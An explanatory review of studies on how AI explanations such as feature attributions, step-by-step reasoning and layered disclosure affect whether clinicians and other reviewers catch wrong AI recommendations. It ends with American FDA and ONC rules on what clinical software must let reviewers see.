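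Experts often disagree about these choices, and nobody can know whether a different one would have saved a particular patient, so the researchers couldn't mark the advice as right or wrong. They chose four real cases in which the advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. The experiment therefore shows how doctors handle advice they are inclined to dispute.

The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that nobody had yet tested prospectively on patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and laboratory results. For each group, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on which patients survived in the past.

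Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and then saw a different display for each of the other three:

- The first gave only a written recommendation.
- The second added a feature attribution, which showed the five measurements that had contributed most to the model's choice of group for the patient.
- The third replaced the attribution with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimate of their value and coloured by how often clinicians had used them.

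The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43) when it came with the feature attribution than when they saw only text. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever of the three displays they saw, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the study could have missed a real difference. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may have affected the ratings.

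The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers see how the advice influenced them.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decisions. |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or postponed others. |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted all of it when unsure and otherwise decided for themselves. |
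| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time. |

One of the negotiators agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with the general plan and was happy to let the AI set the amount of fluid. A third had no real objection to a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

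A study that counted only complete agreement would record the first of these decisions as a rejection, even though the AI influenced it. A better record would list the treatment, dose and timing separately, next to what the clinician had planned before seeing the advice.

To accept one part of a plan and reject another, a clinician needs reasons for each part. The feature attribution couldn't provide them because it explained only why the model had put the patient in a particular group, not why patients in that group should get a particular treatment. One clinician wondered why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, would be a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors. The clinician couldn't see the connection, so they went against the AI.

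The chart of alternatives was more useful for negotiation because clinicians could compare plans. It also showed which treatments were popular. One clinician gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few others had done so, while another was "highly suspect of what other people do". A common treatment isn't necessarily effective, although the model has more data for estimating its effects.

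Some of the recommended doses also looked absurd. One clinician compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The model's fluid doses were low because its developers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and patients had presumably received little fluid in most four-hour periods. If the screen had explained this, clinicians could have ignored the amount and still considered giving fluid.

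Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. For example, they could raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to judge whether more fluid would probably help. The model had no access to these results, so the results could help settle a disagreement between clinician and model about fluids. Some clinicians also wanted a randomized trial of the system before trusting it. Without good evidence on patient outcomes, it is impossible to say whether the negotiators made better decisions than the clinicians who ignored the AI.

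### Explanations from language models

Language models can give their reasons in prose, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI help. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

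| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis.

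In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnoses just as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they didn't. They also accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was faulty, compared with 90.8% when it was sound. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but they don't seem to have been rejecting answers because of flaws in the reasoning. These findings give little support to the study's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

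Part of the 12-point gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. But that analysis excluded some of the most informative cases, and a second analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format itself may therefore help doctors, perhaps by persuading them to accept correct answers.

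The radiologists who saw lists were much more likely to follow a wrong first suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so doctors stop considering others. The 80% figure comes from only a few cases, and GPT-4 didn't fail on exactly the same cases in each format, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists from a language model made less-experienced doctors more accurate at diagnosing rare blood disorders but didn't help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the doctors gained much less, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't fix this. The Michigan team found something similar with heatmaps.

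Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

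Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. It found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is some evidence against routine copying, but it doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. The notes could also have been similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors, or because they paid little attention to it.

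## Layered explanations tested against full detail

Heatmaps and step-by-step reasoning gave doctors more to look at but did little to help them reject wrong advice. Progressive disclosure instead hides most of the detail until the reviewer asks for it. Researchers often recommend this for AI explanations, but whether it helps a reviewer catch a mistake probably depends on which facts she sees before asking for more.

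### From hidden controls to hidden reasons

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) traces the idea to the Xerox Star, an office computer from 1981, and to early word processors. Designers hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer early errors and learn the system more easily. Anyone who needed the hidden controls could still open them.

Designers of layered AI explanations hide reasons instead of controls, so users are less likely to notice what is missing. People usually notice a missing command because they can't finish their task without it, but a reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without knowing that the reason to reject it was one click away.

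Suppose a model uses twelve facts to make a recommendation, and one of the less influential facts is wrong. A shortened explanation lists only the top three, so a reviewer can't find the error from it. A full display lists all twelve, and a reviewer who reads them all may find it. A layered display lists the top three and puts the other nine behind a button, so a reviewer can find the error only if she presses the button and reads the rest.

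A short explanation can also be wrong about the case under review. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) describes a house-price model that adds $17,000 per bathroom for most houses but $68,000 for large ones. A summary with only the $17,000 figure would mislead anyone checking the price of a large house. Bo and colleagues propose explaining typical cases first and then adding what changes in unusual ones. That order is sensible for learning how a model behaves in general, but someone reviewing one large house needs to see the exception straight away.

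Showing everything at once creates its own problem, information overload, in which people miss the part that matters because so much is on display. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes AI experts who complained of explanation tools with "30 plots slapped down", and reports that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) argues that layering removes the need to choose between too much and too little detail, because the system can produce the detail and let users decide when to open it. This is a design recommendation, and it assumes that users can tell when they need more detail.

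### A meter for emotions

Springer and Whittaker arrived at progressive disclosure after testing a system called the E-meter, which estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. They trained a linear model on 6,249 short texts by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. The model used only the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. As a user typed, each word the model recognised moved the result up or down on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers expected the result to be about 16 points off on average, so users had errors to find.

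The whole-text display was a gauge that became fuller and greener for positive writing, and emptier and redder for negative writing. The word-by-word display also coloured each word the model recognised, from green for positive to orange or red for negative. The same model produced the ratings in both displays.

For Study 1, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online, then excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both displays and predicted how accurate each would be. They expected the word-by-word version to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, compared with 4.24 for the whole-text version (p = 0.022). They then used each version to write about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each display, and trust in the two did not differ significantly.

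Participants were asked about accuracy before use and about preference afterwards, so the study doesn't show how many changed their minds. Their comments suggest why the word-by-word version lost its advantage. Thirteen people found the highlighting distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the displays. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it took the context of their writing into account, but the model used only individual words.

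Other participants lost confidence after seeing the model make mistakes. One had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the E-meter marked as unimportant, and they "couldn't get past that".

In Study 2, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students and analysed the ten interviews with usable recordings. Half the students saw the coloured words while they wrote, and the others saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some students wanted the system to highlight only the most emotional words. Several objected that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research has linked frequent use of "I" with low mood.

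Four of the 12 students thought the gauge and the coloured words contradicted each other. They expected a text with more green words than red ones to get a positive rating, but the model gave some words much more weight than others. For example, if "angry" subtracts 12 points and four mildly positive words add 2 points each, a text with four green words and one red word still ends up 4 points lower. One student worked this out after looking more closely at the word "upset".

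Another student pressed the button, read the coloured words and wanted to press it again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker took this as a hint that explanations should come in steps. They proposed showing the rating alone first, then a one-sentence explanation, then the few words that contributed most, then the remaining words, and finally information about the data and the model.

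Springer and Whittaker also sketched a version for medical risk scores. A doctor would begin with the score and a short explanation, then open the features that contributed most, then similar patients and their outcomes. The last layer would let her change a patient's details and see how the risk changed. They didn't test either sequence.

One of their reasons for starting simply is a problem if the purpose is review. They suggest that users may benefit from early feedback that "hides potential system errors" and lets them form rough ideas about how the system works. This may be reasonable for a mood diary, where a misread word does little harm. But the person who wrote "isolated" had found a relevant fact that the model gave no weight, and the gauge alone would have hidden this. The writer would still have needed to check the overall rating, since other words could have made up for the omission.

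Detail can also lead people to object mistakenly, as they probably did when they complained about "I". Springer and Whittaker could have compared how well the writers recognised bad ratings with each display, because the writers knew how they had felt. They reported preferences, trust and workload instead, so their results don't show which display would better support disagreement.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

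*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured whether people corrected a model's errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Everyone saw the model's prediction and the same eight facts about each apartment, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some also saw the model's formula.

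The simpler of the two models used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model explained most of the variation in prices, but it did not use the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom it would give $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. The apartment had no real sale price, but people who estimated its price without a model gave lower figures.

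In the first experiment, people who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the formula, even though seeing that figure might be expected to make the problem easier to notice.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of showing the model's workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing (Manhattan prices) | People corrected the inflated price less. |
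| 2 | 750 | They cut prices to a tenth, closer to the national median. | People corrected it less. |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model. | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess what the model would predict. | People corrected it less. |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. | No significant difference |

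The table covers the three-bathroom apartment. Results for a less unusual one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, and one possibility is that they stayed close to that guess when giving their own estimate. People who knew the formula could work out a high figure, while those who didn't tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout and so started from a lower one. The other possibility is that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

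Experiment 4 removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the price less unless they also saw a warning. This makes distraction the more likely explanation for at least part of the effect.

Experiment 3 suggests that reviewers might catch more errors if they form a view before they see the model's. But that experiment differed from the first two in other ways, such as having a shorter training phase, and the researchers compared its results with those of the earlier two only informally.

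The warning in Experiment 4 is more useful evidence for designers because the researchers assigned it at random. It was a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking participants to take this into account. Participants who saw it moved further from the inflated price, whether or not they could see the formula. The message added no new facts, since the bedroom and bathroom counts were already on the screen.

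This is the best support in the four experiments for putting contrary evidence in the first layer. If a fact could show that the output is wrong, a reviewer should see it without having to open anything or pick it out from a list. The formula can go in a later layer because it describes the model and adds no information about the apartment.

The support is indirect, however. The researchers knew which apartments would mislead the model, whereas a real system would have to detect such cases itself. They also showed the warning only where it was justified. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions, so frequent false warnings could make their estimates worse.

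More detail didn't help on the ordinary apartments either. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula with all eight features made larger errors than people who saw any other display. This finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they left that idea for others to test.

### Depth and layers as separate choices

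Anik and Bunt (2026) tested layering in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, including how developers collected it, what it contained and what it was suitable for. This information can help a reviewer judge whether the system is reliable for a particular case. For example, if a hiring model learned mainly from data about recent graduates, a recruiter might be careful with its rating of a 55-year-old.

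The study tested summary and detailed explanations, each with and without progressive disclosure, on 32 participants. This lets the researchers separate the effect of how much an explanation contains from the effect of revealing it in steps. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

| What participants reported | Detailed instead of summary | Layered instead of unlayered |
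|---|---|---|
| Trust | Higher | No meaningful change |
| Understanding | Higher | No meaningful change |
| Learning | Higher | Higher |
| Mental workload | Higher | No reliable reduction |

Participants preferred the detailed explanations despite the extra effort. Layering made them feel that they had learned more, but it didn't reliably reduce their workload, the benefit designers usually expect. There may have been little workload to reduce, since *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a workshop paper that discusses the same study, reports a moderate average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations. A study of 32 people could also miss a modest reduction.

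*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the project by one of its authors, claims that layering reduced the workload of detailed explanations to about the level of summaries, and that users preferred summaries. The abstract of the published paper contradicts both claims, and the workshop paper agrees with the abstract.

People can think they understand a system when they don't, so Anik and Bunt also asked participants to describe the system's advantages and disadvantages and assessed how accurate their critiques were. In the workshop paper, they doubt that this measured understanding very well. A person can list plausible weaknesses without understanding the system deeply. Answers are also hard to mark because two people can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

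Anik and Bunt's earlier study gives another reason for caution. In that study, 39 people critiqued an automated hiring system after reading about its training data as either a story or questions and answers. They found that the format could affect both what people emphasised and how accurate their critiques were. A more accurate critique might therefore mean that the reader understood more, or that the format led them to write about things that were easier to get right.

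In the 2026 study, participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. Anik and Bunt suggest that people may have looked for information that supported their first impressions. If so, a reviewer who is inclined to accept a recommendation could open every layer, read only the reassuring parts and become more confident. Summaries sometimes left people uncertain, which is uncomfortable but may be the right response to a system they know very little about. No participant had to make a decision with real consequences, so the study can't show whether detail or layering leads people to accept more wrong outputs.

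Some designs instead show explanations one after another, so the user doesn't choose whether to open them. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten people work through three kinds of explanation in sequence and ten others examine all three at once. The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly. However, the groups were small, and satisfaction wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed an error.

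*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a layered system that starts with a plain-language summary and shows the text behind a classification on request. The planned evaluation will measure understanding, trust, mental effort and willingness to rely on the system. All four measures could improve even if users accepted more of the system's mistakes. A better test would give users a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of each they override when the explanation is layered and when it all appears on one screen.

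### A refused benefit claim in three layers

In an invented case, a man applies for a housing benefit for people with less than €10,000 in savings. An AI system recommends refusing him, and a benefits officer has to decide whether to follow its advice. The benefit's rules don't count recent compensation for an injury as savings.

| Layer | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| First | Recommendation: refuse. The claimant had €14,200 in savings on 3 May, and the limit is €10,000. Strongest fact against refusal: an insurer paid him €6,000 on 28 April. If this was injury compensation, his savings for this claim are €8,200. |
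| Second | The bank statement with the payment marked, the letters he sent with his claim, and the rule on compensation. A link opens the complete file. |
| Third | Last year the office rechecked 200 refusals in which one recent payment had taken the claimant over the limit. It reversed 50 of them (25%). For all refusals because of savings, the figure was 4%. |

The officer can't reject the recommendation from the first layer alone, because the €6,000 might have come from a life insurance policy that the man cashed in. She opens the bank statement, where the payment is labelled only "settlement". She then reads in the insurer's letter that it was compensation for a broken wrist. Now she can override the refusal and record a reason that somebody else can check. If the letter had been about a life insurance policy, she would have accepted the refusal with better grounds than before.

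The software doesn't need to know what the payment was for in order to put it in the first layer. It only needs to calculate whether the answer could matter. The man is €4,200 over the limit, so excluding a payment can reverse the refusal only if

payment > €14,200 − €10,000 = €4,200

A €300 birthday present fails this test wherever it came from. If several payments pass, the software could show the one most likely to be exempt, judging by past cases.

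The track record is in the third layer because it can't show whether this particular payment was compensation. But the officer should see it first if it gives a strong reason to doubt the recommendation, as it would if the office had reversed most of the refusals it rechecked.

If the officer refuses the claim, the refusal letter should contain the same first layer. The claimant knows why the insurer paid him, and he has more reason than the officer to look up a bank statement from April. He may also know something that isn't in the file, such as that he shares the account with his sister and half the money is hers. The software can't list a fact it doesn't have as the strongest one against refusal, but the claimant can raise it once he sees that the office counted the full €14,200.

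The same claim could instead appear on a screen with 40 fields in database order. Field 12 is "savings: 14,200" and field 31 is "other credits, last 90 days: 6,000". The officer has to connect the two and remember the rule about compensation. If she spends five seconds on each field, she needs three minutes and 20 seconds per claim. At 60 claims a day, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes reading fields, not counting the time to read letters.

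Even if she reads all forty fields on the screen, she can't tell what the payment was for, because they don't include the insurer's letter. The first layer gives her more of the evidence she needs, even though it contains less data.

Full detail does have one advantage. A reader of all forty fields may notice something that the designer of the first layer didn't anticipate, such as an account that belongs to the claimant's father, who has the same name. In Allegheny County, staff may have caught faulty risk scores because they still opened the original records. The benefits office should therefore keep the complete file easy to open and have officers read some claims in full.

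### When nobody opens the second layer

If the officer never goes past the first layer, she sees only a shortened explanation. This could be common. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reports that exhausted users described working on autopilot, but it gives no figure for how often people leave a layer closed. Springer and Whittaker's second study can't show this either, because participants pressed the button as part of the procedure.

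People are also unlikely to open layers at random. Springer and Whittaker argue that users examine a system closely only when it does something they didn't expect. A first layer that shows "savings €14,200, limit €10,000, refuse" contains nothing unexpected and looks the same whether the refusal is right or wrong. The officer therefore has no more reason to open the records of a man with a broken wrist than those of anyone else over the limit.

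The number of wrong refusals that officers catch from the records is roughly

errors caught = wrong refusals × share opened × share recognised once opened

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong refusals, officers recognise the error in 60% of the files they open. If they open 10% of the files, they catch six errors. If the contrary fact in the first layer leads them to open 70%, they catch 42. Making the second layer clearer would help much less, because officers who opened only 10% of the files would catch at most ten errors, even if they recognised every error they saw.

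The contrary fact will also appear in many claims that the system was right to refuse. In the invented audit, the office upheld 75% of the refusals it rechecked, so most of the extra reading would confirm the recommendation. Some officers might reverse correct refusals because the first layer made them doubt the recommendation. The office has to count both these reversals and the wrong refusals that officers uphold before it can say that the display works.

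The software also needs a rule for claims with no serious fact against the recommendation. If it always fills the space, officers will learn to ignore it. If it leaves the space empty, they may assume that somebody has checked everything, much as doctors may have read a missing AI rating as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. It would be safer to display "no recorded payment would change the result" and list what the system didn't check, such as who owns the account.

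Before an officer can confirm a refusal, the office could require her to state what the €6,000 was for. She can answer only by finding the letter, and if she gets it wrong, the claimant has a specific statement to dispute. This would be better than requiring her to open the records, which guarantees a click but not that she reads the page. Software that lets clinicians drill down to the basis of a recommendation has the same limitation. The office could also ask for her own view of the savings before it shows the recommendation, as in the third apartment experiment, or leave the recommendation out altogether.

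The office can find out whether its first layer is good enough by adding test claims with known errors to the officers' normal work and recording which layers they open. If officers catch most of the errors using only the first layer, it doesn't matter much that they leave the others closed. If they keep missing errors that a letter in the second layer would have revealed, the office should move the relevant fact from that letter into the first layer.

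## American rules on what clinicians can review

Hospitals buy much of their software, so their doctors usually see whatever the supplier chose to show. Two American agencies have tried to influence what suppliers display. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves some medical software unregulated if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, has required suppliers to describe their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

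### How software avoids becoming a medical device

Under American law, software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the four criteria for the exemption:

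1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

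The pneumonia model that the Michigan researchers tested would fail the first criterion, however good its explanations, because it analysed chest X-rays. Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third criterion, so the exemption concerns only what clinicians can review.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide several kinds of information, either on the screen or in the product's labelling:

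- **Intended use:** what the software is for, which clinicians should use it, and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Method:** a plain-language summary of how it arrives at recommendations, for example by statistical modelling or from the views of an expert panel.
- **Validation:** what data the developers relied on and how the software performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely.
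- **The individual patient:** the relevant facts about her, and any values that were missing, corrupted or unexpected.

FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which test results matched which criteria in a guideline. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too. To avoid information overload, developers should put the information most important to the decision first and make further detail available.

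The FDA's guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means only that the agency recommends something. A developer can take another approach as long as clinicians can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The fourth criterion is in the statute, though, so a developer has to meet it to get the exemption.

The criterion is about what the software is intended to do, so software could meet it even if doctors often followed its wrong advice. Doctors in the experiments with misleading diagnoses did this even though they had the patient's history and test results. FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

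### Decisions with no time for review

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much information it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also expects urgency to increase automation bias, which includes both relying too much on the software and failing to act when it gives no prompt.

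One of FDA's examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. But if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device. Both versions could show the doctor the same inputs and cite the same studies, but with the 24-hour prediction she might have to act before she could read the validation results.

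Regulation can partly make up for the missing review, because the FDA can examine the evidence for a stroke alarm before an emergency. But it can't check whether a nurse entered a patient's blood pressure correctly, so hospital staff still have to catch such errors, preferably before the alarm goes off.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". In its examples, FDA counts predicting a heart-failure hospitalisation from daily readings as time-critical, but doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. These examples don't make clear how FDA would treat software that supports a decision due by the end of the week.

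### One example that passes and one that fails

The FDA gives examples of software that meets the fourth criterion and software that doesn't. One example that meets it is software for patients with the lung disease COPD. It uses a patient's age and average number of steps per day to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest scan or spirometry (a breathing test). The doctor sees both inputs, the date of the measurement and how the software collects the data. The doctor also gets a plain summary of the analysis, a comparison with similar patients, and a warning if many days are missing or the daily counts vary a lot.

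Suppose a 68-year-old patient averaged 5,200 steps a day in April and 3,100 in May, and the software suggests spirometry. It warns that the May average comes from only 19 days, because his tracker recorded nothing on the other 12. The doctor can work out how many steps he would have had to take on each missing day for his true average to be unchanged:

(31 × 5,200 − 19 × 3,100) / 12 = 8,525

He would have had to walk much more than usual on the days without data. That is possible if he takes the tracker off for long walks, so she asks. He says he sprained his ankle in early May and his breathing is no worse. The drop in steps is real, but it is no longer a sign that his COPD is progressing, so she can postpone spirometry and record why. If he had said he now gets out of breath on the stairs, that would have been a better reason to order it than the step count alone.

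In the example that fails, software suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the findings in her latest mammogram report. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. They state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and what its outputs mean, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA still regards the software as a device because the doctor can't adequately see which information it considered, doesn't get enough detail about the development and validation data, and can't tell which factors most influenced the recommendations.

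Suppose this software puts an ultrasound at the top of the list for a woman whose latest mammogram showed no change. The doctor sees the same list whether the software took account of her dense breast tissue, which can hide tumours, or mistakenly read last year's report, which described a lump that turned out to be a harmless cyst.

The 100,000 training cases aren't enough to answer this question, and the total offers little general reassurance without a breakdown by site. If 96,000 came from one hospital, the other nine sites contributed fewer than 450 each on average.

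FDA also describes two tools that rank drugs using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. With the cancer tool, the doctor can read the full study reports, see which studies best match her patient, and check the warnings on the drug labels. The depression tool shows which patient information it used but doesn't provide these other details, so it fails. A doctor using it might know that the software had considered her patient's age of 80, but not that the studies behind the top-ranked drug had excluded everyone over 65.

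### Thirty-one facts about a model

ONC took a different approach in HTI-1, a rule it published in January 2024. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page describes the aim as giving clinical users "a consistent, baseline set of information" about the algorithms they use. The office could reach most American clinicians through certified record systems, which support more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

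The rule covered what ONC calls predictive decision support interventions. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes any technology that supports decisions with a model that learned relationships from training data. The definition could include a model that predicts missed appointments, because it isn't limited to diagnosis and treatment.

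Suppliers of record systems had to describe a set of "source attributes" in plain language for each tool of this kind that they provided as part of their product. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, counts 31 attributes. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), which contains the text of the requirement, groups them under nine headings.

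| Heading | What the supplier had to describe |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | Situations in which users should be cautious, and known risks and limitations |
| Development | Who was in the training data, how well they represent the intended patients, and whether the tool uses inputs such as race or age |
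| Fairness | How the developers tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where the data came from |
| Performance | How accurate and fair the tool was in tests |
| Maintenance | How often someone checks its performance, including on local patients |
| Updates | The schedule for updating and retesting it |

The rule let a supplier say that some of this information was unavailable, for example if nobody had tested a tool on outside data. The supplier also didn't have to describe tools that a hospital obtained elsewhere, even if their results appeared in the same record system.

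Suppliers had until 31 December 2024 to comply. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they could display the descriptions directly, let users drill down to them, or provide a link. A description of the training data could therefore be several clicks away from the prediction a doctor was reading.

### Information about the model and evidence about the patient

The 31 attributes are all model-level information, which is the same for everyone the tool assesses. Case-level information concerns an individual patient, such as the test results the software used and the dates they were recorded. FDA's recommendations include both.

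Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is at high risk of returning within 30 days of discharge. According to the tool's description, 30 of every 100 patients it flags do return, but only 12 of every 100 flagged patients on dialysis do. This patient is on dialysis, so her doctor has reason to doubt the warning, though he can't tell from these rates whether she will return.

Suppose the screen also shows that the software counted four hospital stays in the past year. The doctor knows that three of them were planned procedures to maintain the patient's dialysis access. This gives him a specific reason to question her score, but he needs the tool's description to know what kind of mistake he has found.

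If the description defines this input as emergency stays, the count should be one, and someone can correct the record and run the tool again. But if the tool counts every stay, the record is right and a rerun would give the same warning. He can still object that three planned procedures don't show that the patient's health is unstable, and override the warning for that reason. He should also tell the supplier, because other dialysis patients probably have the same problem.

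A doctor can sometimes object to a recommendation using model-level information and a fact he already knows. If the developers tested a tool only on adults and his patient is 15, he has good reason not to rely on its recommendation, although it may still be correct. A hospital also needs model-level information when it decides whether to buy a tool or switch it on. When a doctor disagrees with a tool about one patient, though, his objection usually comes from case-level information.

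### Why ONC is dropping the source attributes

On 29 December 2025, about a year after suppliers had to start providing the source attributes, ONC proposed removing them. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The final rule eliminates only 14 of the 60 requirements for certified record systems, down from 34 in the proposal. But when ONC revised the rules for decision support, it still removed all the source attributes and suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

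ONC argues that many certification requirements cost suppliers money without improving their products. In the final rule, quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC predicts that developers "will have more time to support providers’ specific technological needs". The government expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

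ONC also wants certification to focus on exchanging data between computer systems. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), it said it was responding to suggestions to remove requirements that were redundant or not focused on such exchange. A description of a model's training data doesn't help one hospital send a patient's records to another, so it was an obvious candidate for removal.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also gave reasons specific to decision support in the proposal: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. For the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

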